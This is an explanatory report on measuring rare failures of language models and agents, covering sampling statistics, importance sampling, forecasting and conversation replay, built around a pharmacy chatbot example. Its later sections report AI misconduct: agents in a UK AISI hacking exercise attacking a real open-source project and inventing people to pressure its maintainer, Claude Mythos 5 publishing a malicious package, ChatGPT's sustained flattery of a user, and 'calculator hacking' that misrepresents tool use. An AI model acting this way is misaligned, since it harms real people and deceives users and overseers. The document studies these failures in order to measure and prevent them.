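Deciding whether to warn customers takes little more testing. At a failure rate of 3.0%, about 600 of the 20,000 people who asked last year got a dangerous answer, with an interval of 320 to 1,080. If the logs are gone, nobody can tell which customers those were, so the chain should warn all 20,000 whatever the exact number.

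Bringing the repaired chatbot back is the most demanding decision, because the chain has to show that the failure rate is below a limit. If the limit is 1%, 300 runs without a failure would be enough. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail that test 26% of the time. A test of 630 runs that allows up to two failures is equally strict on a chatbot with a true rate of 1%, and it passes the one with a 0.1% rate 97% of the time. Testing whether the repaired chatbot fails less often than the old version usually takes more runs.

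Those runs have to cover many rewordings. Suppose one rewording in 20 fails 20% of the time and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 1%. If the chain spreads 300 runs over only six rewordings, it has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, because it will probably miss all the rewordings that fail. With 300 different rewordings, run once each, the chance is 5%.

Computing costs rarely limit any of this. Broadwater puts the cost of running 225 prompts 50 times each, including a model grader, at about $0.95 per model. Larger models that reason at length cost far more, but the pharmacists' time is still likely to be the main expense. At half a minute per answer, each pharmacist needs about 21 hours to read the 2,500 answers in the main test.

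Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. Measuring the incident prompt's 7% to within two points either way takes about 625 runs, and to within one point about 2,500. If the regulator set the limit for wrong doses at one in 10,000, the chain would need 30,000 runs without a failure to show that it met the limit, and each pharmacist would need 250 hours to read them.

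## Measuring failures too rare to find by repetition

Some failures matter even at rates far below one in 10,000, because companies use the same model at enormous scale. A model that answers a million questions a day and gets one in a million dangerously wrong gives about one dangerous answer a day. An investigator who ran 3,000 tests would have a 0.3% chance of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, she would need about three million runs, which would take each pharmacist 25,000 hours to read.

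If a model answers $n$ questions and fails on each with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $np$. A million questions a day with a failure rate of one in a million gives an average of one failure a day. Some days will have none and others two or three, so the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%. The table assumes that the pharmacy's developer licenses the same model to many companies, and that the model answers a million questions about paracetamol a day across all of them.

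| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Failures at the pharmacy (20,000 questions a year) | Failures across the developer's customers (1 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 a year | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 a year | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 5 years | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1 in 50 years | 1 a day |

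The pharmacy can settle most of its own questions with ordinary runs, but the developer can't, because a failure rate that the pharmacy would take five years to notice would harm the developer's customers ten times a day. For both, $n$ must count only the kind of question the rate was measured on, not all of a chatbot's traffic.

### The exact probability of one text

An investigator with the weights can calculate the probability of a particular text without running the model over and over. She gives the model the prompt followed by the text, reads off the probability of each token in turn, and multiplies these together:

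$$P(\text{text}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. A text can be unlikely as a whole even if every token in it is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model will write exactly that text about 0.5% of the time.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues used this calculation in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) to find out how easily a model repeats passages from its training data. In one example, an open model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance. A test at a temperature of zero would miss the passage every time, because one of the 50 tokens was only the model's second choice. To check the method, they generated 1,000 continuations for each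 of 250 passages, and the results matched the calculated probabilities.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book, calculated the chance that it would produce the next 50 tokens word for word, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 passages. They counted a passage as memorized if that chance was at least 0.1%. Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

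The 0.1% threshold is cautious for a scientific claim about memorization. Cooper and colleagues note that courts may need a different one, since a passage that takes thousands of attempts to extract may pose little practical risk. They also report later work in which they could often extract passages near the threshold almost word for word in a single attempt, so a low probability under ordinary settings doesn't always mean the risk is low.

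The settings matter because Cooper and colleagues assumed that the software draws only from the 40 highest-scoring tokens. Under that rule, a passage with even one token outside the top 40 has a probability of exactly zero.

The log contains the answer the woman received, so the investigator could calculate its probability. If it has 60 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, the chatbot would write that exact answer about 1.5 times in a million runs. But the incident prompt failed in 7% of runs, nearly 50,000 times as often, because the chatbot can recommend too much paracetamol in a huge number of ways. To get the rate of dangerous answers, the investigator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, and no formula identifies the dangerous ones.

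The investigator can add up the probabilities of the dangerous answers she already has. The sum is a minimum for the failure rate, though usually a very low one. She can also calculate the exact chance that the next token is "6" after "The maximum is", but this applies only to answers that begin that way.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way of estimating the rate for a whole class of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to harmful answers from chatbots. For the pharmacy, the steps would be:

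1. Make an altered copy of the chatbot that gives dangerous doses more often.
2. Run the copy on the prompt, say 500 times, and grade every answer.
3. For each failure, calculate the exact probability of that text from the original chatbot and from the copy, and divide the first by the second.
4. Add up these ratios and divide by the number of runs. Acceptable answers count as zero.

Suppose the chain has repaired the chatbot, which now answers "6 grams" once in 10,000 runs. The altered copy gives that answer once in five runs, so 500 runs of the copy produce about 100 such answers. The copy gives this answer 2,000 times as often as the repaired chatbot, so each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 runs, or one in 10,000. In 500 runs of the repaired chatbot, the investigator would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

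Real answers vary in wording, and each wording has its own ratio. If $x_i$ is the answer from run $i$, $p$ is the original's probability of writing it, $q$ is the copy's, and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ runs is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The copy must be able to produce any answer that the original can, or the estimate will miss some failures. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending some of the original's probabilities into the copy's.

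A copy that fails more often doesn't always give better estimates. The ideal copy would give only dangerous answers, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every ratio would then equal the true failure rate, so one run would be enough, but building that copy requires already knowing the rate. As a copy moves further from the original, its failures become less like the original's and the ratios vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore tried a range of settings on a tenth of their prompts and kept the one that should give the steadiest estimates.

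### Five models and 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues first showed why the method is needed. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and another model graded the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
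|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests with at least one flagged answer, which rises with the number of runs, so 74.0% isn't Llama's failure rate. The grader's mistakes could also inflate that figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000 would report at least one failure in 10,000 runs for 63% of requests that never failed. The grader seems to have made fewer such mistakes on Olmo's answers, since it flagged none of the 10,000 for 82% of the requests, but its accuracy on Llama's answers may be different.

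Next, they estimated the failure rate for each request from 1,000 runs of an altered copy. The estimates generally matched the rates from the 10,000 ordinary runs. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs for the same accuracy, and 500 runs were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

The comparison provides little evidence below that. A request that fails on average once in 10,000 runs will produce no failures in 37% of 10,000-run tests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their ordinary counts are less reliable for very rare failures, and they left out the requests with no failures. The evidence is therefore good for rates around one in 1,000, weaker at one in 10,000, and absent at one in a million.

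They also tested harmless questions that might tempt a model to invent facts or flatter the user. Invented facts are closer to the pharmacy's problem than harmful requests are. The method worked with about 5% of the usual number of runs, though they used only 20 questions for each behavior. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer. Importance sampling gains an investigator little when failures are common enough to count by re-running the prompt.

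Finally, they had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safeguards. This harmless rewording shifted some failure rates by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. The worst case doesn't show what a typical rewording does. Ordinary runs could easily confirm the 28% rate but not the one in 8 million. The low estimate may mean that the original wording is very safe, or that the altered copy of the model never gave the harmful answers that the original model was most likely to give.

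### Failures that the altered copy never shows

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot makes two kinds of dangerous mistake. It gives a maximum of 6 grams in 2 of every 100,000 answers, and in 8 of every 100,000 it recommends two tablets every four hours with no daily limit. The altered copy gives the first answer 20% of the time but the second only once in 100,000 runs.

In 500 runs of the copy, the investigator will see about 100 answers with the first mistake and almost certainly none with the second. She will estimate the failure rate at about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Another 500 runs will almost certainly give about the same figure, so her results will look precise. Each set of 500 runs has a 0.5% chance of including the second mistake. The original makes that mistake eight times as often as the copy, so one occurrence would count as eight failures and raise the estimate to 1.6%,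 160 times the true rate. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but almost any single test will be wrong.

She can look for signs of this problem. If one answer contributes half of the total, the estimate depends heavily on that answer. If the logs or the ordinary runs contain a kind of mistake that the altered copy never made, the estimate is probably too low. She can also repeat the test with a copy altered in a different way.

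Even a flawed altered copy can show that a system is dangerous. Missing some failures can only lower the average estimate, so that average is at most the true rate. Because the estimate is never negative, it exceeds 20 times its average at most one time in 20. An investigator who estimates one failure in 10,000 can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in 200,000, whatever the copy missed. This holds only if she has read the failures to confirm that they are real and not grading errors, and chose the copy before the runs she reports.

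No similar argument gives an upper limit on the failure rate. To get one, the investigator needs either a very large number of ordinary runs and the rule of three, or an assumption about the failures she didn't see.

### Rare failures across many inputs

Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and ask how often the model answers it badly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead vary the input and ask how often a random input would trigger a particular output. Their models always pick the top-scoring token, so each input always gives the same output.

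The researchers used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot, and eight types of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code. To find the true probabilities of different outputs, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model. They then chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and tested each estimation method with only 65,536 runs.

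One approach applies importance sampling again, this time to the inputs. The software searches for inputs that trigger the output, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The other approach can estimate the failure rate without finding any input that triggers the output. Its main version records the model's internal numbers for each input, splits them into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 inputs, and the software counts how many would trigger the output. The method works only if the two parts vary independently.

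Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching for triggers can be impossible even in principle. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a secure hash function, the probability of any particular output is easy to calculate, but nobody can find an input that produces it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no trigger and reports a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but an investigator wouldn't have those probabilities. The approach that recombines internal numbers avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

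The better method therefore depends on which error is worse. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. They also introduce a new estimation method. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, it did better than the recombining approach on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombining approach could do better because it tends to overestimate.

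When the failure is a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, overestimating its rate keeps the chatbot offline longer than necessary, while underestimating it can put people in hospital. A finding should state whether the method tends to overestimate or underestimate the rate.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

A developer that has tested only 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, uses a method from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods.

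They measure a failure rate for each test prompt and look only at the highest ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest rates. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

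Suppose the pharmacy's investigator tests 1,000 wordings and finds that one in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time and the worst fails 1% of the time. Going from the worst one in 100 to the worst one in 1,000 lowers $-\ln Q$, where $Q$ is the failure rate, by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase in the number of wordings lowers it by another third, the worst of 10,000 wordings would fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

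Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. An investigator cannot know beforehand whether her forecast will be one of those.

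The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for all the rates instead of using only the highest. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of many prompts gets one answer. That chance can be high even if no single prompt fails often, as in the opening table.

In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because that is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods by using importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentence's probability. From 30% of their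 7,725 rewordings, they could reliably predict the highest failure rates among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the rest were probably new versions of requests in the first group, which makes the test easier than predicting failures on a new topic.

Jones and colleagues forecast to at most about 1,000 times their test size, and they assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That assumption would fail if many people began asking about a new brand of painkiller, or if people adapted their prompts to the model.

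### Reaching a rare failure in stages

If a rare failure happens in steps, investigators can measure each step separately. Suppose the repaired chatbot still fetches the outdated leaflet in one search out of 5,000, and gives a dangerous dose 80% of the time when it does. The failure rate from this cause is 0.0002 × 0.8, or one in 6,250. A program can run 50,000 searches overnight and count how many fetch the old leaflet, which should be about ten. The pharmacists then need to read only a few hundred answers that the chatbot gave when given the old leaflet. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it misses dangerous answers with any other cause.

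RARETRAP, a method published in September 2026, uses the same principle but doesn't require the steps to be known in advance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to measure how often models write extremely long answers or get stuck repeating themselves. RARETRAP requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

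RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of those 100 answers sets a minimum length. The software then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts, and keeps a change only if the new answer also reaches the minimum. Once it has 1,000 prompts above the minimum, it keeps the top 100 again and raises the bar. Each completed stage multiplies the probability by a tenth. If $m$ is the number of stages and $n_F$ of the last $N$ answers reach the target length, the estimate is

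$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1}\times\frac{n_F}{N}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target was an answer of 20,000 tokens. The threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about 335 of the last 1,000 answers reached the target. This gave an estimate of 0.0335%, or one in 3,000, after 3,700 runs. Ordinary sampling would have found one or two such answers in as many runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest answers, the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

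The tests used 40-token prompts that the software had assembled at random, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as reference measures, not as rates for ordinary users. The Nemotron Nano 9B model wrote overlong answers 54.5% of the time on one set of random prompts and 0.93% on another, so the choice of set matters a great deal. When ten open models were tested on the same set, their estimates ranged from 0.13% to 100%, which is useful for comparing the models with one another.

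Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four cases and found that the averages agreed, but they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those cases. The theory also assumes that a prompt always gets the same answer, which was true of their open models but not of the two commercial ones.

The pharmacy could use the recommended dose in place of length, since 4.5 grams is worse than 4 and 6 is worse still. But if the chatbot always answers either 4 grams or 6, the method has no intermediate values to work through. The investigator would also have to replace the random strings with realistic questions and find a way to make small changes to a question that keep it realistic.

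### When an official finding can rely on such an estimate

Estimates like these are most useful for showing that a failure is too common. Suppose a regulator tests the developer's model and gets an importance-sampling estimate of one dangerous dose in 100,000 answers, or ten a day at a million questions a day. Dividing by 20 gives the 95% minimum of one every two days, or about 180 a year. The regulator could require a repair based on that lower figure alone.

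A developer that uses the same method to claim a rate of one in 10 million has much weaker evidence, because the altered copy may have missed the most common mistakes. The claim might still justify ranking several repairs by priority, but it shouldn't be the only reason for declaring a model safe.

Before putting any such estimate in a finding, the investigator should check that the method reproduces a failure rate she has already counted. She could use the incident prompt, which failed in 7.0% of ordinary runs. If importance sampling gave 1%, she would know that the altered copy was missing some of the failures. A correct result wouldn't prove that the method works for rates of one in a million, but it would rule out gross errors in the calculation.

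As with ordinary runs, the investigator can't use an open model's failure rate as an estimate of the chatbot's. Angell and colleagues studied small open models that answer a single question without a separate reasoning stage, and Wu and Hilton's models were far smaller. Importance sampling also needs the original model's probability for each text, and in a conversation the probability ratios multiply with every turn, which makes the estimate less stable. If the developer won't release the weights, it could calculate the probabilities of answers that the investigator sends it. She could then check some of these probabilities by counting how often short, common answers appear in ordinary runs.

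A finding should give the estimate as an order of magnitude, such as "roughly one in 100,000", along with the method, the prompts and the likely direction of error. A figure like 0.00104% would imply more precision than any of these methods has been shown to have at such low rates.

The developer also has evidence that nobody else has, in the answers already sent to customers. At a million questions a day, three days of traffic contain three million answers, as many as an investigator would need to look for a one-in-a-million failure. A program could search those answers for dangerous doses, but customers would already have read them.

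## Re-running long conversations and agent tasks

Every test so far has used one question and one answer, but many harmful exchanges develop over several messages. Suppose the pharmacy's investigator finds a second customer in the logs, a man with toothache who sent the chatbot 12 messages on a Friday night. In his fourth message he asked for the daily limit of paracetamol, and the chatbot said 4 grams. By its 12th reply it was telling him that 6 grams would be fine for one weekend. His last message was "just for tonight and tomorrow?", which makes no sense without the earlier messages, so the investigator can't just paste it into a new chat and run it 500 times.

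She has to decide how much of the conversation to keep as the prefix, the part she holds fixed while the system generates the rest again. Failure rates from the same log can differ greatly depending on where the prefix ends.

### Three ways to replay a conversation

The simplest replay regenerates only the harmful reply. She gives the snapshot everything up to the man's last message and has it write the 12th reply 500 times. If 175 of those replies allow more than 4 grams, the failure rate is 35%. The method is the same as re-running the woman's question, but with a longer prompt. The 35% is the chance of a dangerous answer once the conversation has reached that point, and it does not measure how many conversations get there.

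To find out where the risk rose, she can regenerate each of the 12 replies 500 times, keeping the logged messages before it unchanged. Four of the 12 results are enough to show the pattern.

| Reply | What the man had just written | Dangerous answers in 500 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Asked for the daily limit | 5 | 1% |
| 7 | Said the pain was getting worse | 10 | 2% |
| 8 | Asked for the real limit, if 4 grams was only "cautious" | 60 | 12% |
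| 12 | Asked about "just for tonight and tomorrow" | 175 | 35% |

The risk jumps at the eighth reply. In the log, the chatbot's seventh reply kept to 4 grams but called it a cautious figure, and the man asked about that word in his next message. The investigator can test whether the word caused the jump by deleting it from the seventh reply and regenerating the eighth. But the man's message would then ask about a "cautious" figure when the chatbot had not called it that.

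The same flaw affects any replay that continues past the first regenerated reply, because the logged messages respond to replies that the chatbot never gave in the new run. Suppose the new eighth reply firmly tells the man to stop at 4 grams, and his next logged message is "great, so two more now". The chatbot is now talking to someone who seems to have ignored it. Whether it repeats the warning or gives in, the investigator is measuring a conversation that no customer would have had. If she rewrote his messages to fit, she would be writing part of the evidence herself.

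To replay the whole exchange, she needs someone to play the customer, usually another language model. She gives this simulated user the man's situation (toothache since Thursday, no dentist until Monday), samples of his writing, and an instruction to respond to whatever the chatbot says. Suppose she runs 300 conversations from the first message and 24 contain a dangerous dose, a rate of 8% with an interval of 5.4% to 11.6%. This rate estimates how often someone in the man's position would get a dangerous dose at any point in the conversation. It doesn't conflict with the 35% she measured from a later point, because most of the new conversations never reach that point.

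The 8% estimate depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real customers, and it may be more polite or more stubborn than they are. Suppose 210 of the 300 simulated customers pressed for more after hearing the limit, and 23 of them got a dangerous dose, compared with one of the 90 who didn't press. If only 30% of the real customers in pain in the logs press for more, the failure rate for real customers is about 4%, half the first estimate. The investigator should make this comparison before reporting anything. She can also mix real and simulated conversations and ask the pharmacists to pick out the simulated ones. If they can do it easily, she should rewrite the simulated user's instructions and start again.

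### Small risks over many turns

A small risk per reply can add up to a large risk over a long conversation. If each of 200 replies has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the formula already used for repeated runs gives about an 18% chance of at least one dangerous reply.

In practice the replies aren't independent. Suppose each conversation has 200 replies, nine conversations in ten are completely safe, and in the tenth each reply has a 1% chance of being dangerous. The average risk per reply is still 0.1%, but only 8.7% of conversations contain a dangerous reply. With the same average risk, that share could be as low as 0.1%, if the same few conversations fail at every reply, or as high as 20%, if no conversation fails twice.

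The exact version of the formula uses $h_t$, the chance that reply $t$ is dangerous when none of the earlier replies was:

$$1 - \prod_{t}(1-h_t)$$

The investigator can't get the rate for whole conversations by putting her 12 branching results into this formula. All 12 come from the same history, which she picked because it ended badly.

Anthropic's September assessment of its four break-ins has some of the best evidence that an AI system's steps depend on one another. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, published a malicious software package on a public site during a hacking exercise. Anthropic replayed points near the model's harmful actions, with and without an added reminder to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing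 it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

So one more turn of activity made a large difference, although the instruction hadn't changed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. If the pharmacy's chatbot behaves similarly, a warning in its system prompt may have less effect on the 12th reply than on the first. The investigator could check this by moving the warning closer to the end of the conversation and regenerating the 12th reply.

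### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

The best-known example is a real conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto. Over three weeks in May 2025, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times reported the case that August. Its reporters had models from Anthropic and Google take over the conversation at different points, and these models responded much as ChatGPT had.

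This prefix replay shows a weakness of using one model's log to test another. Each new model read a long record of ChatGPT's enthusiasm as if it had written it itself, and language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. The test is good evidence that a long conversation can lead several different models to continue that enthusiasm. It doesn't show that any of them would have led Brooks to the same point from his first question. Testing that would require starting each model from the beginning with a simulated Brooks.

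Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the log itself. In October 2025 he reported that automated graders had found "unwavering agreement" with Brooks in more than 85% of 200 sampled ChatGPT messages. This rate describes a single conversation that drew attention because it went wrong, so the 200 messages are a sample of one for any claim about ChatGPT's users in general.

### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

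The largest test of prefix replay started from ordinary conversations, most of which had gone well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked whether OpenAI could forecast, before releasing a new model, how often it would misbehave. They used about 1.3 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

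The researchers picked user messages at random from conversations with the older model, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. A model grader then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the real rates with those forecast from the earlier replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

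Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior in three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and much of the correlation comes from predicting which ones. If every forecast had been exactly five times too low, the correlation would have been 1. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

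Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehavior whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Where both methods applied, replay predicted the right direction 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%, barely better than chance. Across all the kinds that changed that much, including those the hard prompts don't cover, replay was right 84% of the time.

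It did less well against the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

| Compared with | Kinds of misbehavior | Replay was closer for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from hard prompts | The 9 that both methods cover | 6 of 9 |
| The previous model's rate | All 20 | 11 of 20 |
| The previous model's rate | Those that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
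| The previous model's rate | Those that changed less | 3 of 9 |

On average, replay predicted no better than assuming no change. Many kinds of misbehavior were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Replay is more useful when something has changed, as is usual after an incident, because the company has just repaired its system.

### The calculator error

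The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which ChatGPT uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which removed any error caused by people having talked to the older model about different things. The replayed rate still didn't match the real one, so the main fault lay in the replay environment, the software and tools around the model. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from what served real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

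The pharmacy's investigator can copy this check. She takes 2,000 logged dose questions, regenerates the answers with the snapshot, and compares the failure rates of the new and original answers. If 2% of the original answers were dangerous and only 0.1% of the new ones are, her snapshot is missing something, perhaps the outdated leaflet. Without this check, she might report 0.1% as the chatbot's failure rate.

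OpenAI's rates apply to single replies because the grader judged only the last reply in each conversation. Converting them into rates for whole conversations again raises the problem of dependence between replies. Williams and colleagues tried generating several turns in early experiments, and this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But later turns may matter more to an inquiry into a conversation that slowly went wrong than to a forecast of average misbehavior. Their study also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

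The choice of logs matters too. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during the life of one release than between successive releases, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations would have made better prefixes than a sample from a long period. For an inquiry into a past incident, the equivalent is conversations from the weeks around it.

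Investigators without logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, as a weaker substitute. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations as prefixes for each model, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. WildChat may be less useful for other companies' models because all its conversations are with ChatGPT, and a general collection is unlikely to contain many questions about paracetamol.

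### Replaying agents without the real world

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions change the systems it uses. If it deleted a file at step 40, a replay from step 50 needs a copy of the computer with that file missing. Reconnecting the agent to the live systems could repeat the harm under investigation.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes what the computer would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some network services.

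Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. The second result is impressive, but both the simulator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, and the team had improved the simulator over eight rounds against that judge. A person or a different model might detect differences that this judge missed.

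### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Sometimes investigators already have repeated runs, because the incident happened during a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, was running agents through a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them with internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

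AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs (8.2%) an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4% if all the runs had the same chance of going wrong, but the models differed greatly.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Failure rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
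| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% is an average over the mix of models AISI tested, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

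Even the intervals for single models are too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without going outside it. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation, but a finding should give a separate rate for each version of the instructions. AISI also stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so an agent that had done nothing wrong by then would count as a success, even if it was about to misbehave.

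### Replaying the worst run

The 20.9% is the chance that a fresh Mythos 5 run went wrong at some point. Anthropic also replayed the worst run and published the results in October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In replays from one point shortly before the attack on the open-source project, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. As in the toothache example, the rate is much higher when the replay starts just before the failure than when it starts from the beginning.

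Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's own notes to warn that it could harm real people, it began the attack in only 13% of replays. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. This is another example of the momentum effect, and it suggests that a safeguard would be most effective before the attack starts.

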